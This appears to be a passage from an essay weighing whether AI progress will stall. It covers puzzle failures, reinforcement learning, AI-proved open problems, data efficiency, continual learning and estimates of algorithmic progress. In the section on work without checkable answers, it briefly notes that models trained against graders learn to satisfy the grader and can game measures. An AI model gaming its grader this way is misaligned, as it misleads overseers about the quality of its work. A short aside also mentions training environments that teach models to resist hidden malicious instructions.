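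But slips don't explain the failures on smaller river crossings. The same model failed on a version with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve, and made its first illegal move after about four moves. It seems to have had no working plan. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that its training data contained few such puzzles. So the paper had mixed two faults. The model was unreliable at carrying out a procedure it had learned, and it also lacked the ability to solve an unfamiliar type of puzzle.

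The two faults need different fixes. A model that lacks the logic fails even on small cases, and asking again doesn't help. A model that has the logic but slips does well on small cases and makes scattered mistakes, so a program that checks each move can catch them and have the model redo those moves. With such a checker, a model that gets 99% of moves right can finish ten disks by repeating about ten moves. The stall argument holds only if models lack the logic, or if they are unreliable at work that nobody can check easily.

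### Training on right answers

The models that did best on these tests had learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. Companies began to use this method at scale in late 2024. Typically, the model writes, say, sixteen attempts at a maths problem, and training then makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution or mark the steps.

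DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the clearest account of the effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a model that had only been pretrained and rewarded it almost entirely for right answers. During training, its score on a contest for strong American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands without anyone asking for longer ones, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches. Pretraining gives a model little practice at this, because most published text gives the finished argument without the false starts.

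Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned how much reasoning ability reinforcement learning had added, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The trained models scored much higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more of the problems when given dozens or hundreds of attempts.

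A made-up example with 100 problems shows how this can happen. The untrained model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance on the other 20. The trained model has a 90% chance per attempt on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the untrained model solves about 4 and the trained model about 54. With a hundred attempts per problem, the untrained model solves nearly all of its 80, while the trained model solves 60. Training has made the model much more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but has narrowed the range of what it tries.

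Later work has found that reinforcement learning does more than draw out abilities that pretraining had already put there. If it did only that, the gains would end once it had drawn them all out, which would support the sceptics. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, pointed out that a model with hundreds of attempts at a numerical answer will sometimes reach it through bad reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be right as well as the answer, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model at every number of attempts on several of the tests.

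The length of training matters too. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider mix of tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original model failed to solve however many attempts it had. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner experiment. They invented functions that alter strings of letters, so no model could have seen them before, and taught a model each function separately. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions then taught the model to combine functions it had never seen together, and to handle longer combinations than any in its training. Training it to imitate correct examples of the same pairs did not teach it these skills.

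The best reading of these results is that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do occasionally, and with enough varied training also builds new skills out of old ones. The difference matters less for research than it may seem, because an ability that shows up once in a million attempts is of no use to anyone who can't make a million attempts or can't tell which one succeeded. The sceptical reading also implied that progress in reasoning would soon level off.

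Progress in logical reasoning hadn't stalled by the autumn of 2026. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and its top level, Tier 4, consists of problems meant to take specialists a long time. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. It also solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The scores show that pretraining and reinforcement learning together kept working, but not how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, because pretraining improved over the same months.

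### Proofs of open problems

Open problems are safer evidence than benchmarks because they have no known answers that could have leaked into training. Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* describes how fast assessments of AI on such problems changed. In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt put the models at about the level of a contest problem. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, prominent in its field, about how often the same distance can occur among *n* points in a plane.

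On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its latest internal model one attempt at each of about 4,000 open problems, with roughly three hours of heavy computing per attempt on average. The model solved about one in ten. Whole research communities had spent years on these problems, and several of the results answered central questions in theoretical computer science, Aaronson's own field. OpenAI had used a team of 10,000 agents for an earlier result on fluid flow but did not use such a team this time, so it is hard to attribute the results to brute force.

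One of the results was a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns systems of simple equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns, counted in a cycle like the hours on a clock. It holds that even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard. Roughly, this means that no fast method exists unless a huge range of other hard problems have fast methods too. If the conjecture is true, the standard approximation methods for many practical optimisation problems are already about as good as any fast method can be.

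Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. At first she said that the paper was horribly written, with irrelevant citations, and that she could not get through it without help from AI. She also found its central construction unlike anything in the literature. After studying the paper for several weeks with Khot and others, she was lecturing on it, and described a new kind of error-correcting code as its main innovation. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

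Mathematics also shows how well a checker can compensate for mistakes. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the version written for the proof checker Lean is 17 million lines long, and that an attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages. If a model made a mistake in one line in a million, its chance of writing all 17 million correctly on the first pass would be about 1 in 24 million. But Lean rejects faulty steps, so the model can redo them and doesn't have to get every line right the first time.

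Without a checker, errors still get through. OpenAI's October release included partial progress on the Hodge conjecture, which had to be withdrawn because of a sign error. Human mathematicians make mistakes too. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed ten years earlier. That proof turned out to be wrong, and an AI system later proved the conjecture in November 2026.

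More than one company's model has this ability. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that two classes of algebraic problems differ. Researchers had treated this question since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the proofs' techniques look similar and that both proofs end with one of the oldest forms of argument in the field.

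The same post describes a result for which it is unusually clear who did what. The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest set of roads that connects every town on a map, given the cost of building each possible road. Any method has to look at every possible road at least once, so its running time can at best be proportional to the size of the map. A method that uses random choices already achieved this. The best method without random choices missed it by a factor that grows extremely slowly, and closing that gap had been a major open problem for decades. Moshkovitz had spent about two years on it.

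Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) solved this problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's 6.2 Astra and describe their own intellectual contribution to finding them as minimal. Once the ideas were found, the three experts checked the argument, simplified it and made it clearer, which is work that a senior researcher might once have given to a student. This reverses the usual picture of AI assistance, in which a person has the idea and the machine works out the details.

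This is also an advance in algorithms, so it is a little closer to AI research than a theorem about prime numbers would be. Still, the question was famous, and everyone agreed beforehand on what would count as an answer. Solving it shows that a model can find and follow a long argument that nobody had found before, but not that the model would have picked the question or would do as well on work without a checkable answer.

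These results refute premise 1 of the stall argument as it applies to logical reasoning. Systems built with current methods (transformers with a chain of thought and reinforcement learning) have produced long, difficult and correct arguments on problems whose solutions could not have been in their training data. The model failed on nine in ten of OpenAI's problems, but every human who had tried those problems had also failed, so its failures don't support the premise.

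### What models still get wrong

A sceptic can reply that a system may prove great theorems and still be unreliable at simple things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google researchers, tests for this with 544 questions that are easy to explain, easy for people to answer, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

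The questions come in families of four close variants, so the researchers can measure whether a model answers correctly every time or only sometimes. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and in every family they got at least one of four tries right. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average score fell to 85.8%, and the best of them scored 92.4%. Weaker models fell much further, and for the worst the gap between being right sometimes and being right always was 80 percentage points.

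Occasional slips would account for much of the drop among the best models. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. Errors compound the same way in the Tower of Hanoi, but over 1,023 moves instead of four. This matters for agents, which take hundreds of steps per task and can't always check each one.

Visual perception also accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helps far less there than it does with text and symbols. That makes sense if the model has misread the picture, because further reasoning from a wrong observation doesn't correct it. If the same proportion holds for a model that gets 3% of questions wrong, its non-visual mistakes make up less than 1% of all its answers. The test is also harder than everyday use, since the researchers chose questions partly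 because leading models did badly on them. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* adds that models had made significant progress on it in the previous six months.

The evidence therefore fits poorly with the scenario from the think tank CFG in which models still fumble basic reasoning in 2026. Models do still make basic reasoning errors, but rarely, and mostly on tasks that involve images. Difficulty with images should not be much of a handicap in AI research, because most of what a researcher reads off a chart, such as how a model's error fell during training, is also in a file of numbers that an agent can read directly.

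## Checking the limits that sceptics name now

As models got better at formal reasoning, sceptics turned mostly to four other weaknesses. Models need enormous amounts of data to learn, and they stop learning when training ends. Developers don't know how to train them well for work that has no checkable answer. And models may be unable to produce ideas that are more than recombinations of old ones. Any of these could be the L of the stall argument. The evidence is thinner than it was for logical reasoning, and much of it comes from essays and interviews rather than experiments.

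### Learning from few examples

A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, between 50,000 and a million times as much. These estimates come from *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay by Dwarkesh Patel, published by his Dwarkesh Podcast. The gap remains after a model's basic training. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even counting the teenager's sixteen years of watching the physical world, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times as much data.

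Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of data. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. Training helps only if some of those attempts succeed, so companies first teach the model each skill by paying experts, often hundreds of them, to demonstrate it.

Defenders of the models often say that evolution gave people a long pretraining of their own. Patel answers that the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store anything like the terabytes of weights in a leading model. Evolution more likely supplied a good learning procedure, which would make the gap between people and models a difference in algorithms.

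Premise 3 of the stall argument says that more compute won't remove the limit, and here there is a formula to test it with. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to several hundred training runs in 2022, gives a model's error in predicting text as

$$\text{loss} = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants, with *α* about 0.34 and *β* about 0.28. A bigger network shrinks only the middle term. When developers split compute optimally between network size and data, the middle term is *β*/*α*, or 0.82, times the data term. An infinitely large network would remove the middle term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 before the loss returned to its original value. Developers could then cut the data by a factor of 1.82<sup>1/0.28</sup>, or about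 8.5, which would shrink a gap of 50,000 to about 6,000. So premise 3 looks strong for this limit, as long as the formula holds far outside the range in which people fitted it.

It is unclear whether training methods have become more data-efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on a wide range of combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Filtering probably matters more for small models than for large ones, and Patel and Han think the main value of new recipes was to make very large runs possible. They did not test whether text written by models can extend the supply of training data. If it can't, they write, the main driver of pretraining progress will stall, because people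 aren't producing another internet's worth of text.

Models' ability to predict text may already have stalled once, between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. It barely changed over that period in the figures that OpenAI released in late 2026, which the blogger thezvi lists in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but then improved a great deal up to GPT-6.2. Part of the stall could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured this ability, but if a shortage of data caused it, the shortage didn't last.

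### Which comes first, automated research or better learning?

AI research takes many skills that people learn by practice, from designing experiments to running a huge cluster of chips. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from July 2026, makes the case that collecting data on those skills will take years. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues there that efficient learning can't help where the data doesn't exist, either because the knowledge is in somebody's head or because it depends on studies that nobody has run. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, training would first need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and people would need more time to learn how to use such data.

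Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, sees the same problem as a supplier of practice environments to AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Only skilled attackers can design good tasks for this, and there are few to hire. McIntyre says that if you try to go too fast, "you'll just produce slop".

Forethought, a research group that studies how fast AI could advance, has published the fullest answer to this kind of argument. It says automated researchers, working on digital tasks inside a data centre, would find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, so nobody would have to collect the large amounts of data that today's methods need. The algorithm would probably work for other tasks too, because learning procedures transfer much better than trained networks. The AlphaZero training procedure,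 for example, produced networks that mastered chess and Go, but the chess network can't play Go. If 1,000 people recorded their work for four months, an algorithm that good could learn from about 300 years of experience in their job.

The difficulty is that automated researchers have to exist before they can find the algorithm, so they have to learn research by today's data-hungry methods. Forethought concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates good research taste, and what models learn by reinforcement learning still transfers rather poorly between tasks. In the worst case, developers would have to build separate training material for most parts of the research process.

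AI might reach Forethought's milestone while still learning badly, because it works fast, runs in many copies and has read millions of texts about current methods. At that milestone, a company would progress as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. In practice, people would go on doing the parts of research for which there is little data. Forethought guesses that research labour would by then be ten times its old amount. If labour accounts for half of research progress, software would improve about three times as fast (10<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 3.2).

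That speed-up is large, but it comes from partly automated research, so the reply works in a weaker form, in which people and agents find the better algorithm together. This is plausible because data efficiency is easy to score. Researchers can train models with different methods on the same few hundred million words and compare how well they predict new text. Agents that learn slowly can still run thousands of such trials, but the best method in a small trial may not be the best in a full-sized run, and checking takes compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

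Forethought also describes a later handicap, which it calls a paradigm tax. Models are good at using the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. Whatever AI invents to replace it will have no such body of writing, so AI may be worse at using its own inventions than at using ours. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping the acceleration. A step that would have taken four months might take six, and the next might take six weeks instead of a month. Steps would keep getting shorter in this way if the handicap were proportionally the same each time. A reader commenting on the article gives a reason to doubt that it would be. If research taste has to keep up with a changing field, researchers must keep acquiring new taste from a handful of examples, so acceleration may need human-like data efficiency from the start.

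### Learning on the job

A new employee knows little about the company on the first day and a lot after six months. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. The model learns from what it reads during a session, often quickly, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless someone saves that as text or trains it into a later model.

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, called this a huge bottleneck. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the debate that followed. Patel did not expect a solution within a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that the problem was serious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence that it was easier than it looked, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

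That year is nearly over, and the prediction looks too optimistic. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) still contains the complaint that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. GPT-6 can solve a famous mathematical problem but can't replace Patel's video editor.

One reply to Patel on Dwarkesh Podcast argued that most of agents' failures had more ordinary causes than their lack of learning. Agents at the time did worse than people who had three hours for a software task, usually because the agents got confused or were bad at working as agents. If that was right, the lack of learning should matter more now, since agents complete tasks that take days and have more to remember.

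Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, is sceptical of runaway progress but expects companies to overcome this limit. In the newsletter's *State of play of AI progress* (2025), Lambert thought it was probably already feasible to keep training a model while customers used it. Lambert's concern was that a constantly changing model leaves no time for the usual safety training.

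The workarounds also suit AI research, because most of what happens in a laboratory is recorded in code, logs and results. An agent can read these at the start of a session, and the company can train its next model on them. The records leave out what people seldom write down, such as a feeling that some class of idea always looks good in small trials and then disappoints. So the limit slows an AI researcher down, but I don't expect it to block one by itself.

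### Work without a checkable answer

When people or another model grade work that no program can score, the trained model learns to satisfy the grader, which is not always the same as doing good work. Some work also takes too long to grade. Patel's interview *Terence Tao* gives the example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets but kept their orbits circular. His predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's older Earth-centred system, so a training program that rewarded accuracy would have rejected the better theory. Astronomers kept working on it because of a kind of judgement that nobody has managed to describe explicitly.

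AI researchers get feedback sooner than astronomers did, and Patel argues that their field has many proxies for progress that can be checked. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is defining a measure that a model can't game.

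Recent history partly supports Wu. Lorica reports that GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An automated researcher rewarded only for better text prediction would have missed one of the main advances of those years. The advance did show up in mathematics tests, but somebody had to decide that those tests mattered and that reinforcement learning deserved a large share of the compute.

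AI research does need this ability, at least for choosing directions and measures. Agents still show poor judgement on research that is new to them. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 many people were discussing research taste as the main obstacle to automation.

### When models train on their own output

If data and graders are scarce, models could write and judge their own training material. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews attempts to do this and finds that most level off quickly. The gains from Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, end after a few rounds. Models with no outside information about what is right often fail to correct their reasoning, and sometimes make it worse. More elaborate systems that rewrite their own code still rely on benchmarks and scoring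 rules that people supply.

Model collapse is a separate problem, in which each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output and loses some of that output's variety. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents. A model learns this frequency perfectly, then writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If that happens, neither the successor nor any later model in the chain learns the fact.

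Both faults depend on models training only on model output, with no outside check. AlphaZero trained on its own games and became superhuman at chess, because the rules of chess determined who had won. Proof checkers and test suites provide a similar check for mathematics and code. Companies can also mix generated text with human text, which Forethought says often works better than generated text alone. Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that data from models acting in simulations and in the real world may overcome the data shortage fairly smoothly, though it stresses how uncertain any forecast is.

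When an AI company tests an idea by training a model, it also gets an outside check, because the experiment can fail. The levelling-off is therefore weak evidence against automated experiments, but stronger evidence against a model improving its own taste by reflection.

### Ideas that are not recombinations

Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. If so, their ideas should cluster around what is in their training data. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, quotes and tries to answer a related objection about mathematics from the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord grants that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields.

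Patel replies that AI research needs this less than mathematics does. Mathematicians value theorems largely for the concepts they produce, while an AI company is willing to use a training method that nobody understands. Even the transformer was a smaller leap than it looks. Researchers knew before 2017 that attention, its central mechanism, worked well for passing information across long texts, and Douglas thinks they could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Genewein and colleagues add that gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer.

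"Recombination" is a vague term, though, and in hindsight a determined sceptic can find the ingredients of almost any idea in earlier work. A fair test would set a cutoff date in advance, for example by training a model only on texts from before 2017 and seeing whether it arrives at the transformer. Patel suggests a much harder version, with texts up to 1700 and general relativity as the goal. The new construction in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture already counts against the broadest form of the objection.

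Lambert's version of the novelty objection is harder to answer. Lambert wrote in 2025 that trial and error on narrow scores is not what makes someone try to train GPT-3 or scale up reinforcement learning into o1. Language models and reinforcement learning already existed before those projects, but few people were convinced that using far more compute on them would be worthwhile. So for AI research, much of the novelty objection is about judgement, which again raises the problem of training AI for work that nobody can quickly check.

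### Lambert's case for lossy self-improvement

Lambert combined several of these doubts in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026. He argues that AI will become central to AI research, but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than explosive.

Part of the friction is that agents do best when they have one number to improve, whereas building a leading model means improving many things at once without making others worse. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. An earlier field, AutoML, promised to automate the design of models when Lambert was a doctoral student, but it never changed the job.

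Extra agents also bring diminishing returns. A researcher can direct three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of one model tend to propose similar things. A standard result in statistics shows how much similarity can cost. Suppose 10,000 agents each estimate how promising a research direction is, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.1. The average of *n* such estimates is as precise as

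$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\times 0.1}$$

independent ones, which for 10,000 agents comes to about 10. Human researchers share blind spots too, but a company can hire people with different training.

Lambert's remaining friction is that people decide who gets the compute, which Lambert considers minor.

Lambert thought directing 10,000 AI workers at one problem would be nearly impossible, but six months later OpenAI did it with a problem in fluid flow. The answer to that problem could be checked, so the agents only had to find an approach that worked, not agree on which one was promising. The argument about shared errors still applies to work that requires judgement.

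Lambert isn't predicting a stall, but expects at least a year of rapid progress and accepts that AI could replace most remote workers. If a capability index kept rising in a straight line at its old slope, that wouldn't be a slowdown, let alone a stall.

### Why Patel changed the forecast

Patel was a sceptic for most of this debate. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) asked why companies were training models in one office skill after another if they were close to a system that learns as people do. Early in 2026, Patel would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. On November 13, Patel announced a different view, that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

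The speed of progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel thinks the same strengths are useful in AI research, because a system that is very persistent and connects ideas from neighbouring fields could find many improvements that nobody has exploited yet. Another part of the reason was the companies' reports that AI was already speeding up their work.

The work on data supported the same conclusion. Better filtering and better synthetic text account for most of the improvement in public datasets, and machine-learning researchers do that work without expertise in other fields. Agents could try such changes and measure the results, so a data bottleneck might be something automated researchers could work on.

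Patel changed his mind about premise 2, the claim that AI research needs the missing ability. He now thinks a system that learns badly but is very good at machine learning research could make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that the result would be a better learner. He did not conclude that models now learn like people, and he still describes them as worse than humans at almost everything.

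This is a good argument for automating the checkable part of research, but a weaker one for automating the choice of what to pursue. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises several other critics, including Ramez Naam, who says AI can still automate only short chunks of research. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, also cited there, find that each unit of progress costs more than the last, which would slow progress even if models learned as efficiently as people.

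Some tests will come soon. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two predictions for 2027 from the researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. He expects AI to beat any video game on the Steam store and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The hours of practice that AI needs for each new game would show how efficiently it learns from data.

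| Limit | What it blocks | How fast it is shrinking | What would show that it is fundamental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from few examples | Skills with little recorded data, including the use of newly invented methods | Unclear for training; models already learn much faster within a session | Years of well-funded search, with agents helping, barely reduce the data needed for a fixed score |
| Learning on the job | Expertise that builds up over months in one workplace | Slowly, and mostly through workarounds such as saved notes and retraining | Agents with full records of their past work do no better in the sixth month than in the first |
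| Training without checkable answers | Choosing directions and deciding what to measure | Unevenly, as developers find checkable stand-ins for parts of the work | Scores on the stand-ins keep rising while experts see no improvement in models' research choices |
| Ideas that are not recombinations | A new family of methods, if progress comes to need one | Fast in mathematical proof, with little evidence about new questions or fields | Ever larger models trained on texts up to a fixed date never reach the discoveries that people made soon after it |

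## Measuring how fast algorithms improve

The main reply to the stall argument is that researchers have kept finding ways to get the same ability from less compute for more than a decade. Genewein and colleagues treat this as one of three trends that multiply together. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on compute, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of it. The product is a little over 11, which they round down to 10. On this view, researchers will probably overcome an algorithmic limit too, because they have steadily solved such problems before.

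Some of the early measurements came from image recognition. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) compared over a hundred vision models and found that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same approach to text, fitting a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which is a factor of 2.7 a year (2<sup>12/8.4</sup>). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a factor of between 1.8 and 6.3 a year.

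### Separating algorithms from compute

Compute and better methods both raise a model's scores, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed. Ho and colleagues, in the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, separate the two with a simple formula:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here *C* is a model's capability, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and *F* is its training compute. The number *k* sets how much capability rises when a developer runs the same recipe with more compute, and *b* represents the quality of the recipe, including the data.

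Estimating *k* requires models that differ only in compute. Meta's Llama models come in families that share a training recipe but differ in size, and the average *k* across three families, with four models in each, was 0.168. Subtracting *k* log *F* from a model's capability then gives *b* for any model with a public compute estimate. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year.

The last step converts this rise into compute. If *b* goes up by 0.297, a developer can let *k* log *F* fall by 0.297 and still get the same capability. Log *F* then falls by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, so the compute falls by a factor of

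$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

each year. Because *k* sits in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The Llama 2 family alone gives a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of about 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives 0.12 and about 20. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1, which would mean no progress at all, to 50. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to leave it out. Other ways of fitting a curve to the data gave central estimates from 2.7 to 20.

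They also tried the cruder method of picking a narrow band of capability and measuring how fast the least compute needed to reach it fell. The estimates ranged from a 2-fold to a 400-fold reduction per year. One pair of models shows how this can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that month would give a yearly reduction by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million.

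The formula also assumes that a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in small and huge training runs. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this assumption, and later work suggests it is badly wrong.

### Why published rates run from 1.6 to 60

Some estimates concern the cost of running a model rather than training it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied historical token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, so that a model with cheap tokens but very long chains of thought would not look cheap. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, partly because of competition and better chips. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models that anyone can download, since many firms can offer these and none can charge much above cost. Dividing out the improvement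 in chips then left a factor of about 3 a year.

This agrees with the rate of about 3 for training, but Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the agreement is a coincidence. As companies' best models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, so the price of a given score falls even if nobody has found a more efficient way to train the best models.

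Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, got the highest figures. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the required compute fell 16-fold a year. In a weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, it fell 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

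| Source | What has to stay the same | What falls | Years | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Score on easy tests | Training compute of small models, public recipes and data | 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Accuracy of text prediction | Pretraining compute | 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score | Cost of running open models, apart from cheaper chips | 2024–2025 | 3 |
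| Ho and colleagues | Capability across many benchmarks | Training compute of leading models | 2023–2025 | 6 |
| Scher | Capability across many benchmarks | Least training compute that reaches it | 2023–2025 | 16–60 |

Distillation and model-written training data probably explain much of Scher's figure, because the compute used to train the teacher model usually isn't counted. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability for 3% of the teacher's training compute. Such savings are weak evidence about whether progress will stall, because that question concerns the best models.

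Patel and Han's figure is low for the opposite reason. Some improvements have little effect on models as small as the ones they used, and they left out new sources of data and everything that happens after pretraining.

Differences between developers' methods can also distort all the estimates that come from comparing existing models. Anson Ho, who led two of the studies in the table, describes this problem in Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho's 2024 model assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption is false and could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. The error may be serious, since *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach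 a given capability.

Ho's best guess is still that efficiency improves 10-fold a year across all training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he warns that his guess could change from one day to the next. The data don't seem to support a more precise claim than that training efficiency has probably improved several-fold each year.

### One large change and many small ones

If algorithms became 10 times more efficient each year, they would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Because both models are transformers, Ho found it hard to see how the differences between them could account for such a large gain.

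Better data is part of the explanation. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, a year before Patel and Han's experiment supported it. Millidge notes that even reinforcement learning started to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward.

In Byrnes's example, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times cheaper. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, chip-specific engineering 2.5, and better data 8. The three factors other than hardware multiply to 100 over seven years, or a little under a factor of 2 per year.

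The other part of the explanation is size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) first undid well-known improvements in a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements had reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold.

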